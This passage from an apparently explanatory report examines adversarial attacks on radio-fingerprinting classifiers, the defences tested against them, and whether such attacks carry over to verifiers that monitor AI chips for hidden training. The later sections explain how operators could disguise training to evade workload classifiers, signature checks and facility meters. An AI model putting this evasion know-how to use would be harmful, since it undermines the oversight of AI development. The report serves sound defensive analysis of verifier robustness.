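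They then trained new victim networks on ten different transmitters, while the attacker's surrogate was still trained on the original ten. The attack remained almost as effective. Against the GRU, a perturbation at −25 dB, or about 0.3 per cent of the signal's power, caused errors on more than 75 per cent of packets, even though the surrogate was a smaller network.

This is perhaps the most surprising of the individual results, because a network that identifies ten particular transmitters has no obvious reason to share weaknesses with one that identifies ten others. They probably share weaknesses because both have to measure the same kinds of flaw in the same preamble. They use similar features to tell different sets of transmitters apart, so a change that disturbs those features in one network also disturbs them in the other.

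However, half of the attacker's transmitters were the same model as the victim's. The attacker had five LoPy4 boards and five Dragino boards, while all ten of the victim's were LoPy4 boards. It is unknown how well the attack would work if the attacker had no boards of the victim's model.

The last complication was timing, because an attacker can only notice a packet once it has begun, so its perturbation will miss the start. To allow for this, Ma and colleagues left the first two of the preamble's eight chirps unaltered, then added a delay of up to a millisecond. A chirp lasted about a millisecond with their settings, so the perturbation covered between 63 and 75 per cent of the preamble. This was less effective than covering the whole preamble, but more power made up most of the difference. A perturbation that ran continuously, regardless of when a packet began, did worse than one aligned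 with the packet. Sadeghi and Larsson had found that alignment hardly mattered, but they studied a different task and prepared the perturbation differently.

### Why the success rate stops at 90 per cent

Many of the figures in the table are almost exactly 90 per cent. Ma and colleagues found that a universal perturbation's success rate rose with its power up to this level, then stayed there as the power increased further.

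The attack can succeed on only about nine-tenths of the packets, because a strong enough perturbation makes the network give every packet the same label. Each of the ten transmitters sent about a tenth of the packets, so that label is still correct for about one packet in ten. The same thing happened in the example with two timings, where the perturbation made the classifier label every A as B, while B's own readings kept their correct label.

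Universal perturbations tend to do this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that the network gave most of their altered photographs one of a few "dominant" labels, although their method did not target any label. They suggest that these labels cover large regions of the space of possible images. *FG-UAP* (2022) later found that the most common label is the one the network gives the perturbation when it is the only input, so a strong enough perturbation in effect overrides the original image.

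The 90 per cent ceiling comes from using ten transmitters and does not measure how well the network resists the added signal. With *n* transmitters that send equal numbers of packets, the ceiling is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50 per cent for two transmitters and 99 per cent for a hundred. Ma and colleagues emphasise a success rate of 81.7 per cent with ten transmitters, which is about nine-tenths of the maximum.

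An attack that reaches the ceiling is also easy to notice, because the network's owner would see nine transmitters seem to stop transmitting while the tenth appeared to send ten times as many packets as usual. Below the ceiling, the errors could be spread over more labels and be harder to notice, but Ma and colleagues do not say how the wrong labels were distributed in their later tests.

### The combined test

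Ma and colleagues' best-known result comes from a test that combined all these complications. The attacker prepared its perturbation with the first group of transmitters and a surrogate that differed from the victim's network, while the victim used the second group. The test packets were recorded on three days in late January 2023, about five months after the recordings used to prepare the perturbation. The perturbation again missed the beginning of each packet.

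With a GRU as the surrogate and a CNN as the victim, the perturbation caused errors on 81.7 per cent of packets at −18 dB. At that level, it had about 1.6 per cent of the signal's power. Its amplitude, which is proportional to the square root of the power, was about an eighth of the signal's.

Random noise of the same power as the attack was almost harmless. Ma and colleagues write that the attack's success rate was 81.3 per cent higher than the noise's. If they mean percentage points, as seems likely from their other tests, the network mislabelled about 4 packets in every 1,000 with noise and 817 under attack. A designer who tested this system only against noise would have thought it extremely reliable.

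In their conclusion, Ma and colleagues give the result of the combined test as 80.5 per cent. They don't explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.

The choice of surrogate may matter more. The paper gives an exact success rate in the combined test only for the GRU. It reports that perturbations from the other surrogates were also more effective than noise, but that is a very weak test. In the earlier comparison of six networks, attacks on the larger CNN succeeded between 52.3 and 86.8 per cent of the time when the surrogate was a different network. An attacker who picked a surrogate blindly might do considerably worse than 81.7 per cent.

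### How much the attacker knew

The attacker in the combined test had a great deal in common with the victim, although Ma and colleagues describe the attacker as having almost no prior knowledge of the victim's system. The attacker had never seen the victim's network, its training data or the transmitters the network was meant to recognise.

The attacker knew the radio protocol. Its transmitters used the same frequency, bandwidth and other settings as the victim's, and half of them were the same model. It also prepared its signals with the same special spectrogram, so it knew exactly what form the victim's input would take. Both groups of transmitters were in an office, two metres from the receiver with nothing in between.

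Much of this knowledge would be easy to obtain. LoRa's preamble is public, the boards are ordinary commercial products, and the spectrogram method has been published. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything or query the victim's network for labels. Because the attack still depends on this knowledge, "easily obtained knowledge" would be a fairer description than "almost no knowledge".

The attacker's most important advantage is probably using the same signal processing as the victim, because a perturbation is a list of numbers that has to fit the victim's input. If the victim had used another kind of spectrogram, or the raw signal, the attacker's list might have had the wrong length or altered the wrong features. Ma and colleagues didn't test a victim whose processing differed from the attacker's, so the effect of a wrong guess is unknown.

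The receiver is another. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, argue that the usual white-box, grey-box and black-box categories leave something out when the input comes from a physical device. They propose three levels of access:

| Access | The victim's receiver | The victim's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| Limited | Yes | No |
| None | No | No |

Receivers add their own flaws to the signals they record, so an attacker who has to use a different receiver in a different place gets different training data and builds a surrogate that imitates the victim less closely. Ma and colleagues describe only one receiver, a USRP N210 software-defined radio, so their black-box attacker appears to have had what Albousayri and Hamdaoui would call limited access.

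### Adding numbers to a spectrogram

In these tests, Ma and colleagues also added the perturbation digitally to the finished spectrogram, just before it entered the network, instead of transmitting it. They did this to measure the network's weakness directly and to represent the worst case for the defender.

An attacker with a transmitter can only add its signal to the radio wave before the receiver processes it, and adding two waves is not the same as adding their spectrograms. For example, if two waves have the same frequency and a power of 1 each, their combined power is 4 when their peaks coincide, because the amplitudes add up to 2, and 0 when the peaks of one coincide with the troughs of the other. Adding their powers would give 2 in both cases. Some patterns that someone can add to a spectrogram on a computer may therefore not correspond to any radio signal.

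For the same reason, the figure of 1.6 per cent describes the numbers that enter the network, not how powerful the attacker's transmitter would have to be. The delays in the timing test imitate one difficulty of a live attack, but the signal would also have to pass through the attacker's own flawed hardware and the air. Other researchers have tested this.

Ma and colleagues also did not check whether the receiver could still read the altered packets. Albousayri and Hamdaoui criticize most such studies for this omission. If the added signal corrupts the message, the receiver may discard the packet, and the attacker will have achieved no more than ordinary jamming would.

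### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

The 81.7 per cent success rate is for an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. An untargeted attack is enough for an attacker who wants to cause confusion or lock legitimate devices out of a network. Passing for a particular device requires a targeted attack, which is harder.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated targeted attacks only in the white-box setting with the method that calculates a new perturbation for every packet. They chose one of the ten transmitters as the target and measured the share of packets that the CNN attributed to it, which would be about 10 per cent without an attack.

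| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Perturbation's share of the signal's power | Packets attributed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 21.3% |
| −25 dB | 0.3% | 71.6% |
| −5 dB | 32% | 98.9% |

At −30 dB, the same method caused errors on nearly 95 per cent of packets when any wrong label counted as a success. To impersonate a chosen transmitter almost every time, the perturbation needed about a third of the signal's power, more than 300 times as much. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with each of the ten transmitters as the target and could make most packets pass for any of them, so no single transmitter was unusually easy to imitate.

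They also suggest that a universal perturbation could probably impersonate any device, even if the attacker doesn't know what type of network the victim uses. Their experiments do not support this, because all the universal perturbations were untargeted. The label that dominates depends on the network and the perturbation, and it will not usually be the one an impostor wants.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui's tests suggest that impersonating a device with a small added perturbation is hard. Their classifier was trained on 12 Bluetooth devices, so random guessing would hit the target about 8 per cent of the time. As a baseline for their own work, they tried Ma and colleagues' per-packet method. A small perturbation did only a few percentage points better than guessing, even with full access to the victim's receiver and classifier. A perturbation that could alter each number five times as much succeeded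 about 63 per cent of the time, but only with full access, and it corrupted nearly 15 per cent of the message's bits.

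## What changes over real radio channels, and which defences have been tested

An attacker who transmits a perturbation, instead of adding it digitally as Ma and colleagues did, has to allow for how the signal changes on its way to the classifier.

### Between the antenna and the classifier

A simple model of what the receiver records is

*y* = *h*ₛ*x* + *h*ₐ*v* + *n*

where *x* is the genuine signal, *v* is the perturbation and *n* is noise. The factors *h*ₛ and *h*ₐ describe how much each signal weakens on its way to the receiver and how far its wave shifts. The attacker chooses *v*, but the classifier receives *h*ₐ*v*.

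The shift matters because it can reverse a perturbation. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the in-phase component of a sample by 0.1. If the wave arrives a quarter of a cycle late, it changes the quadrature component instead. If it arrives half a cycle late, it lowers the in-phase component by 0.1. The LoRa devices transmit at 868.1 MHz, where a wave is about 35 centimetres long, so moving the attacker's antenna back by 17 centimetres would reverse the effect. Reflections from walls and furniture can also reinforce or cancel each other, and the result changes when people move around. Engineers call these changes fading.

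Received power also falls with distance. If it is inversely proportional to distance raised to the exponent 2.7, a perturbation sent from 20 metres arrives with 15 per cent of the power it would have from 10 metres. A perturbation set to arrive at −18 dB from 10 metres, the level in Ma and colleagues' combined test, would arrive at about −26 dB from 20 metres. An attacker could transmit with extra power, but would then be more likely to corrupt the packet or attract attention.

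Finally, the receiver prepares the mixture of the two signals for the classifier, and its usual corrections alter the perturbation too.

In *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, Sinha and Soysal simulated attacks tuned to the channel, against a classifier that recognises modulation rather than individual devices. The attacker knew everything about the classifier. When the attacker also knew the exact state of the channel at every moment, which is unlikely in practice, the attack worked about equally well at all distances. When the attacker knew only how the channel typically behaves, and the receiver was two or ten times as far away as the attacker believed, the attack failed unless the perturbation was stronger than the noise. They conclude that attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of the distance.

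Some earlier work is less reassuring for defenders. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) required their perturbations to work on signals the attacker had not seen, and with any shift of the wave. They also limited the perturbations' power and, in some tests, made them resemble natural noise. A program trained to tell the perturbations from noise was almost always right about ordinary ones, but did little better than guessing on those made to resemble noise. Even with these constraints, the attack was effective in simulations of three radio tasks, and using a surrogate model weakened it only slightly.

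These results don't contradict Sinha and Soysal's, because Bahramali and colleagues specified the perturbation's power at the receiver, so their attacker never had to estimate the distance. Neither team studied fingerprinting.

### Attacks sent by radio

*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022) tested a fingerprint classifier with real radios. The classifier had to recognise five transmitters, and the attack used five others, each meant to be mistaken for one of them. When the attacking transmitters sent their own signals, the attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. Replaying recordings of the genuine transmitters raised the success rate to only 30 per cent.

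Restuccia and colleagues blame the radio channel for the low figure, but the classifier was also poor. It recognised the genuine transmitters only 59 per cent of the time, so the replays succeeded about half as often as the real devices. The impostors' own hardware flaws would also have distorted the recordings. A replay is not an adversarial perturbation, though, and the same paper reports that an optimised attack confused the five-device classifier up to 97 per cent of the time on a radio testbed. However, its threat model allows the attacker some feedback on whether an attempt has worked, which Ma and colleagues' attacker did not have.

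*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* reports a much higher success rate for replays, 96 per cent, but this figure is not directly comparable. The study counted a replay as a success if it passed for any of the four transmitters. It also describes its attack data only as recordings made by the attacker, so it is unclear whether anyone retransmitted them by radio.

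Albousayri and Hamdaoui provide the most detailed recent evidence from live transmissions. Small added perturbations failed to impersonate devices in their tests, so they developed a method that imitates the target's hardware flaws in a new message. The attacker had no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. When the researchers fed the imitations directly into a classifier trained on 12 Bluetooth devices, it classified more than 97 per cent of them as the intended device. With 31 devices, the success rate fell to 40–50 per cent, depending on the version of the attack, probably because more devices had similar flaws.

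They then sent the imitations over a cable and by radio. The radio tests covered a clear path of 1.5 metres, the same distance with a metal reflector in the way, and 7 metres in a room with many reflections. The signal was about 400 times as powerful as the noise on the clear path, and only 8 to 20 times as powerful at 7 metres. The success rate fell as the signal got worse, but correcting for the attacker's own hardware brought it close to the rate for signals fed in directly.

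A real radio link is therefore not a reliable defence against impersonation, at least at short range. The evidence on universal perturbations is weaker, because neither Ma and colleagues nor Albousayri and Hamdaoui transmitted one over another device's packets. The 81.7 per cent success rate has not yet been confirmed over a real radio link.

### Fingerprints that change without an attacker

Radio classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Ma and colleagues' networks stayed accurate on new days, but the receiver and its distance from the transmitters never changed.

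Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, used Wi-Fi recordings from 30 transmitters. Their classifier only had to decide whether a transmitter was one of five trusted ones. After training on four days' recordings, it was 88 per cent accurate on a fifth day. That is only about 11 percentage points better than always giving the more common label, which the paper's other error rates imply would have been about 77 per cent accurate.

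Changing the location can do more damage, as it did to the network in the *Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study*. When every transmitter sent the same fixed message, the network stayed accurate as conditions changed. But when an attacker sent that message from its own radio, without trying to imitate anyone's hardware, the network identified it as one particular legitimate device 98 per cent of the time. With random messages, the most common wrong label accounted for only 48 per cent. Good accuracy on a new day therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the hardware.

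The hardware flaws may vary less across settings than the classifiers' performance does. Albousayri and Hamdaoui estimated two flaws, the frequency offset and a constant error in the signal's level, for 12 devices. The estimates distinguished most of the devices and changed little across two receivers, three frequency channels, and both cable and radio. However, the researchers let every device warm up for six minutes before recording, which removes one cause of the frequency drift that Zhang and colleagues found. Classifiers that used the raw signal still did worse in new settings than those given features designed to cancel the channel's effects.

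Better manufacturing could make fingerprinting harder. Albousayri and Hamdaoui note that cheap radios usually distort signals more than expensive ones. If so, a classifier would have less distortion to work with when transmitters are well made, and might need a cleaner signal to tell them apart.

### What the defences achieved

Yuan and Sahay compared several defences on the same recordings, but reversed the usual roles. In their scenario, a transmitter perturbs its own signal to stop an eavesdropper from recognising it, and the eavesdropper uses the defences. The technical problem is the same, since a classifier has to identify a device from a signal altered to mislead it. The perturbations were digital, and the transmitter calculated a new one for each signal using a different classifier from the eavesdropper's. Without a defence, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to as low as 20 per cent.

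The table includes their main results and those of three other studies. Bahramali and colleagues' figures are for recognising modulation, and the rest are for fingerprinting.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Result | Cost in ordinary accuracy | Did the attacker know of the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Yuan and Sahay) | A new perturbation for each signal | Accuracy began to fall at about −27 dB | Some loss in earlier studies | No |
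| Spectrogram as input (Yuan and Sahay) | A new perturbation for each signal | Accuracy stayed at about 60% or 80%, depending on the network | About half a percentage point | No; when it did, the defence failed |
| Subtracting the perturbation (Bahramali and colleagues) | One fixed perturbation | 67% accuracy, against 69% with no attack | Not reported | No; 23% accuracy against varied perturbations designed to resist removal |
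| Randomised smoothing (Bahramali and colleagues) | Varied perturbations | Up to 90% accuracy on the signals it labelled | No label for about half of the signals | No |
| Confidence threshold (*Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study*) | The attacker's own transmissions | Rejected 21% of signals in one test and 5% in another | Not reported | No |
| Change of phase as input (Albousayri and Hamdaoui) | Imitation of a device's flaws | Lowest success rate for the attacker among five types of input | None; it was also the most accurate input | No |

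**Adversarial training** adds perturbed signals with their correct labels to the training examples. It works best when the attack resembles the perturbed signals used in training. One of Yuan and Sahay's networks lost accuracy as the perturbation grew, then regained it when the perturbation became very strong. They attribute this recovery to overfitting, meaning the network learned peculiarities of its training examples instead of becoming more robust in general.

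Adversarial training should work well against a universal perturbation, because the perturbation never changes. In Bahramali and colleagues' simulation of a complete communication system, this training made a single fixed perturbation ineffective, but varied perturbations of the same power still raised the rate of corrupted messages about 10,000-fold.

**Input filtering** tries to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier, most directly by subtraction. The receiver arranges to be sent known signals, subtracts what it expected from what it received, and averages the remainders. Averaging cancels most of the noise but leaves a fixed perturbation intact, so the result is an estimate of the perturbation that the receiver can subtract from later signals. Bahramali and colleagues averaged 10,000 signals, which reduces the noise to about a hundredth of its original amplitude.

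This defence relies on the same property that makes a universal perturbation convenient for the attacker, which is that it does not depend on the signal it is added to. But the defender needs an accurate estimate of the perturbation. When the defender knew the design of the attacker's perturbation generator but not its exact settings, subtracting the estimate made the attack more effective. Fingerprinting may also be harder to defend than modulation recognition, because the exact form of a clean packet depends on which device sent it, which the receiver is trying to find out.

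Yuan and Sahay's preferred filter is a spectrogram. Perturbations calculated for the raw signal mostly affected its highest and lowest frequencies, while their classifier relied mainly on the middle ones. They prove that a perturbation concentrated far enough from the middle frequencies has little effect on them. An attacker who knew about the spectrogram could still mislead the classifier, and accuracy fell further as the perturbation grew stronger. Ma and colleagues also succeeded with an attack prepared for the victim's kind of spectrogram.

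The spectrogram's results are modest even against an uninformed attacker. Accuracy was about 80 per cent when the eavesdropper's network differed in design from the one used to prepare the perturbations, and about 60 per cent when the designs were the same. Always guessing the more common label would give 77 per cent accuracy under any attack.

The other filters have similar limits. Yuan and Sahay tried a network that learns to fill in missing parts of a signal, and its accuracy settled at 67 per cent against the simpler of their two attacks. The intended receiver did better with a network trained to remove perturbations, but the receiver knew in advance what kind to expect. Albousayri and Hamdaoui's best input was the change in the signal's phase from one sample to the next. It is promising because it improved both ordinary accuracy and resistance to impersonation. However, their attacker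 prepared its signals using a classifier that took the raw signal, and they did not test an attacker that knew about the new input.

**Rejection of unfamiliar inputs** gives the classifier the option of refusing to identify a signal. The *Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study* tried the simplest version, which rejects a signal if the network's confidence in its best label is below 95 per cent. It stopped few of the attacker's signals, because the network was usually confident when it was wrong. (The study's table and text disagree about whether fixed or random messages had the higher rejection rate.)

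Training a classifier on examples of untrusted devices worked better. Yuan and Sahay's two classifiers rejected 84 and 86 per cent of signals from ten untrusted transmitters that were not in the training data. But those transmitters were not set up to imitate trusted ones.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to several copies of a signal and labels the signal only if the classifier's outputs for those copies agree well enough. It was 90 per cent accurate on the signals it labelled, but it labelled only half of them, so it was right for about 45 per cent of all signals. The ordinary classifier was right for 69 per cent when there was no attack. This loss might be tolerable if the receiver can request the message again, but not if it must classify each signal immediately.

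A classifier can also use a part of the message the attacker doesn't expect. Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested this by estimating the target's flaws from the first half of a recording and having the classifier identify devices from the second half. The attacker's success rate fell by only 8.5 to 13.7 per cent on average, because the same flaws affect the whole message. This defence might work better against a perturbation designed for a particular preamble, but they did not test that.

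**Several receivers** in different places would each get a different version of the attacker's signal, because distance affects its power and phase. If the receivers identified different devices as the transmitter, the system could reject the signal. This might be a good defence against an attacker with one antenna, but neither Yuan and Sahay nor Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested it. Genuine signals also vary from place to place, so the receivers would sometimes identify different devices when there was no attack.

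## Whether the radio attack carries over to AI-chip verifiers

Nobody appears to have published a test of a universal adversarial perturbation on an AI-chip verifier. Two searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most research on these verifiers appears, found none as of 6 December 2026. The searches would have missed a test published only elsewhere or kept secret by a company or government. Whether the radio attack carries over must therefore be inferred from related experiments and from the conditions under which the attack worked.

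### The nearest published tests

In *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used universal perturbations to keep neural networks from inferring a microcontroller's encryption keys from its power draw. Universal perturbations can therefore work on power readings, at least for a small chip. But an AI operator would have to hide weeks of heavy computation, not just a key, and still end up with a trained model.

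*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reports the closest test on AI chips. Its disguises change how training is run, and none adds a fixed pattern to a reading. The designers of the white-box disguises had inspected one version of the classifier, and that version detected as little as 6 per cent of the hidden training. The 43 and 87 per cent given earlier are for a later version, which Rahman and Tajdari had retrained with examples of other white-box disguises.

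These figures give a rough idea of how well an attack carries over from one classifier to another. The designers studied one version and then faced a different one, much as a radio attacker prepares a perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it against the victim model. The disguises lost much, but not all, of their effect. The comparison is loose because the refitted classifier was trained on examples of similar disguises, while the victim model in the radio tests was not trained on examples of any attack.

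### How the conditions compare

The table compares the radio attack with four kinds of verifier. Device matching is Tee and Happel's method. The workload classifiers come from Rahman and Tajdari, who used telemetry, and from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which used a probe. The signature check is Kimpson's, and the facility meter is the rhythm detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed.

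| Condition | Radio attack | Device matching | Workload classifiers | Signature check | Facility meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Neural network | Distance from stored responses | Random forest | Isolation forest, fitted only to permitted work | Hand-designed search for a rhythm |
| Who controls the signal | The attacker adds to someone else's signal | The operator, but the verifier chooses the seed | The operator | The operator | The operator |
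| Who controls the sensor | The victim | The operator, because the chip measures itself | The operator for unprotected telemetry, the verifier for a probe | The verifier | The verifier |
| Attacker's access to similar hardware and data | Same radio protocol and some boards of the same model | Many chips of the same model, but no copy of the individual chip | The same kind of chips, and published data or code | The monitored chips and the declared work | The whole facility, and the detector's exact settings |
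| Limit on the change | The perturbation must be weak | The response must match the record and arrive in time | Training must stay useful | Training must stay useful and resemble declared work | Training must stay useful |
| Readings behind a decision | One packet | One or two runs | One window or recording, usually 5 to 30 seconds | Three of five consecutive windows | Five minutes, or a running score over a day |

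No verifier in the table matches the radio case on every condition. The workload classifiers come closest, because they learn a boundary from examples of both kinds of work and can decide from a single short reading. Device matching is the least similar. Unlike a radio attacker, an AI operator controls its own signal, which favours the operator over the verifier.

### What a wrong label is worth to the operator

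Ma and colleagues count any wrong label as a success in their figure of 81.7 per cent. Any wrong label would be enough for an operator to fool some verifiers, but not others.

Suppose an operator has shipped chip 7 abroad and left another chip in its place. The operator needs the classifier to label the substitute as chip 7, because any other label would give the verifier a mismatch to investigate.

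Suppose the verifier used a radio-style classifier for ten registered chips, and an attack made it give the wrong label 81.7 per cent of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The substitute would pass for chip 7 in about 9 per cent of checks. With 10,000 registered chips, it would pass in about 0.008 per cent. Universal perturbations tend to push most inputs towards the same label, so the errors would probably be spread unevenly, but this helps the operator only if the most common wrong label is the one it needs. Ma and colleagues made the classifier output a chosen label only when they had full knowledge of it and used a new perturbation for each packet.

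The radio result is evidence that an attack could disrupt an identity check, but not that it could make the wrong chip pass. Disruption can still be a problem, because a third party might want to make an honest operator look guilty, and a verifier that gets many mismatches may stop taking them seriously. Tee and Happel's program picked the wrong chip in 1.2 per cent of single runs, which would mean 120 mismatches in each round of checks on 10,000 honest chips. A second run should remove most of these, but the verifier has to follow up the rest, or the risk of a mismatch will stop deterring cheating.

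If a test only separates training from permitted work, however, the only wrong label for a training run is "permitted work", which is the label the operator wants. An untargeted attack on a training run is therefore also a targeted attack, and any success is a false pass.

However, the overall success rate can be misleading in a two-way test. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 windows of training and 100 of permitted work. A strong universal perturbation then makes it give every window the same label, as happened in the radio tests.

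| Label given to every window | Training that passes | Permitted work flagged | Share of all labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Training | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |

Both perturbations have a 50 per cent success rate by Ma and colleagues' measure, but the first hides all the training, while the second hides none and sets off an alarm on every window. A verifier should therefore measure how much training passes as permitted work, because the average over all labels does not show this.

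Some workload classifiers, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's, can label a recording as non-AI work as well as training or inference. If a data centre has declared only inference, training mislabelled as a physics simulation should still lead to questions. The operator therefore needs the training to be labelled as inference, and an untargeted attack can cause a wrong label but still fail to hide the training.

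Kimpson's signature check has only two verdicts, so any wrong verdict on hidden training is again a false pass. But hidden training has to resemble the declared work to pass, so a change that only makes it look strange would still raise an alarm. In this respect, fooling the check is more like a targeted attack, which took far more power than an untargeted one in the radio tests. This probably makes the check harder to fool than if any change in the signature were enough.

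### Reasons to think the attack would carry over

The best reason for concern is that an AI operator has more access to the monitored devices than the radio attacker had. Ma and colleagues point out that recording a victim's own transmitters would take a long time and might give poor data, because the attacker cannot control when or how they transmit. An AI operator owns the monitored chips and decides what they run, so it can record them as often as it likes under the conditions in which the verifier will measure them. The chip-level studies have also published code, recordings or both, so a verifier cannot rely on operators being unfamiliar with their methods.

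Keeping the classifier's training data secret might not help much either. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew the victim's neural network but had to make its own recordings of the same transmitters. The attacker's universal perturbation worked almost as well as one prepared with full knowledge. Nobody has tested this on AI chips, but an operator that knew the design of a workload classifier might likewise not need the verifier's recordings, because its own chips would produce similar ones.

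The operator may also not need a universal perturbation. A radio attacker uses one because there is no time to calculate a new perturbation for each packet, but an AI operator writes the training program and knows long in advance what it will do. The operator needs to hide only one particular run, so a change that worked on that run alone would be enough.

This makes the lack of a published test less reassuring. Even if universal perturbations failed completely on workload classifiers, a change tailored to one program could still succeed. In radio, tailored perturbations were more effective than universal ones when the attacker knew the victim's system. For an AI verifier, the more worrying radio finding is probably that an attacker could use a surrogate model to prepare a successful attack without access to the victim's classifier.

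Learned classifiers also do badly on unfamiliar inputs, and the AI-chip studies contain many examples. Gargiulo and Kulp tested unfamiliar language models and unfamiliar disguises separately. When their classifier had examples of all four disguises but none of the model being trained, it detected 86 to 100 per cent of the training in the hardest disguise. When it had examples of the model but not of that disguise, it detected 48 to 88 per cent. The operator chooses the disguise, and the classifier did worse with a new disguise than with a new model.

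A classifier can also be fragile in the other direction, raising false alarms. Kimpson fitted one to recordings from the monitored chip and found that 98.8 per cent of the permitted windows used to set its threshold scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero too. Once the first stage had labelled a window as AI, a vote for training from one of the second stage's 500 trees was enough to flag it. This helps the verifier catch hidden training, but Kimpson warns that small changes in declared work could alter which windows are flagged, so an honest operator could set off alarms by accident.

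Some of these points have good replies. A classifier that fails on unfamiliar workloads doesn't necessarily fail after a small change to a familiar one. The hardest disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests was a major change to what the chip was doing, while the radio perturbation was much weaker than the signal.

The classifiers also differ. Ma and colleagues attacked neural networks that take a large grid of numbers as input, while the AI-chip classifiers are random forests that use 30 features in one study and 166 in the other. Small changes add up to less across so few features. This may not protect the forests, however, because a decision tree's output can change abruptly when a feature crosses a cut-off, and no published test shows how small a change can mislead these forests.

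Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, because no disguise can remove the physical effects of training. The verifier can refit its classifier after each attack, but it needs an example of the new disguise to do so. A successful disguise causes no alarm, so the verifier may never learn that it needs one. It would have to keep looking for new disguises on its own chips and refit the classifier before an operator used those disguises.

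The physical argument has a similar gap, because the unavoidable effects of training protect a verifier only if its classifier relies on them. The fall to 43 per cent for one white-box disguise suggests that the classifier also relied on patterns an operator can change.

### Reasons to think it would not

Ma and colleagues added their perturbation directly to the numbers entering the network. The operator can't do this if the verifier owns the sensor. The probes described by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson measure the current, which the operator can change only by changing what the chip does. The published radio result therefore doesn't show that an equivalent attack on a probe is possible.

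If the telemetry is unprotected, an operator can replay old readings and does not need an adversarial perturbation. Such perturbations matter only once the verifier has ensured that the readings are genuine.

However, a verifier-owned probe is less of an obstacle to an attacker than a radio channel. The path from a chip to a probe on its power cable is short and fairly stable, and the probes in these studies are commercial products. An operator could therefore probably learn what signal its work produces at the verifier's probe, but would have difficulty changing the work.

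Converting the radio figure into watts is of little use for judging whether the attack would work on a chip. At −18 dB, a perturbation has about an eighth of the signal's amplitude, so if a chip's power draw rose and fell by 100 watts, a perturbation with the same ratio would be about 13 watts. The radio perturbation worked because it was a precise pattern, and a chip would have to produce a suitable pattern while also training a model. An extra task can add to the chip's power draw, but it can't cancel part of the draw the way one radio wave cancels part of another. The features used with both probes also ignore the overall size of the signal, so a ratio of amplitudes is not a good measure of a perturbation's effect on them.

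The verifier's best protection is probably that changing real work can make it slower or less useful. A radio attacker can spoil someone else's signal without caring what happens to the message, but an operator needs the trained model, so every change has to leave the training useful. All four disguises tested with a probe slowed training considerably, and Gargiulo and Kulp add that the hardest one to detect also limits how much the training can change the model.

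But these slowdowns apply to particular disguises and are not the smallest possible. If someone found a small change that fooled the classifier and slowed training by only 5 per cent, the 29-day run in the earlier example would take less than 31 days, a delay that would deter nobody. A test of adversarial perturbations on workload classifiers would mainly have to find out whether such a change exists.

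Kimpson and colleagues' simulations show that the extra computation needed to hide training can depend heavily on the detector, even when the physics of training is the same. One type of disguise hid 88 per cent of five-minute windows from a simple test for a fixed frequency, without slowing the training. To hide from the detector that follows a changing rhythm, the operator needed an extreme version of the same disguise. In small-scale training experiments, this version required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

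### Detectors with no learned boundary

The rhythm detector has no boundary fitted to examples, so it lacks the accidental quirks that a neural network picks up from its training data. In simulations of undisguised runs, its detection rate was within four percentage points of the best any test could achieve. It used nearly all the evidence in the signal, so an operator has to weaken that evidence to evade it.

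Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that the operator knew the detector, its settings, its threshold and the type of meter, but not the random noise in the readings. This is a stricter assumption than most of the classifier tests made, and in this respect the facility meter has the best evidence among the methods that look for training. But all of the evidence is simulated, and the most effective disguise still hid most five-minute windows. Even without a learned classifier to exploit, an operator can evade detection by removing the pattern that the detector looks for.

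Meters that estimate the amount of computing resemble the radio case even less. The check in Kimpson and colleagues' study of covert computing compares the energy used with the most that the declared work could have needed. Hidden work can only add energy, so only a total that is too high is suspicious. The check assigns no label for an attacker to change, and adding a signal, as a radio attacker does, would raise the total and make it more suspicious.

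However, a verifier that replaced a learned classifier with a power limit would still be unable to distinguish workloads that use the same energy.

### Fresh challenges

Device matching has a defence that the workload checks lack, because each new seed requires a different response. An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation once and reuse it, but nothing in the radio experiments suggests that a single reusable change could turn another chip's responses into the correct ones.

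Fresh seeds alone don't make the protocol secure, because the operator controls the chip's software and can send back any list of numbers. Tee and Happel also require that nobody can predict a chip's response in time, which is untested. This has to hold even against someone who has other GPUs' responses to the same seed, and a large operator has many other GPUs. The radio results provide almost no evidence of how likely a successful prediction is.

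The protection from adversarial perturbations also depends on keeping the direct comparison. Earlier researchers used random forests and neural networks to recognise GPUs from web pages. If a future verifier used such models to handle large numbers of chips or ageing, it would have a learned boundary and the radio evidence would become more relevant, although the operator would still need the model to output the label of one particular chip.

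Fresh challenges are harder to use for monitoring workloads. A verifier can ask a chip to run a short test program, but it has to judge the work actually running, and it can't choose what a data centre's customers ask for. The operator chooses the work that runs and can prepare it in advance.

### One reading or many

Ma and colleagues judged each packet separately. A verifier can watch a training run for weeks, which should help it considerably if separate readings give independent results.

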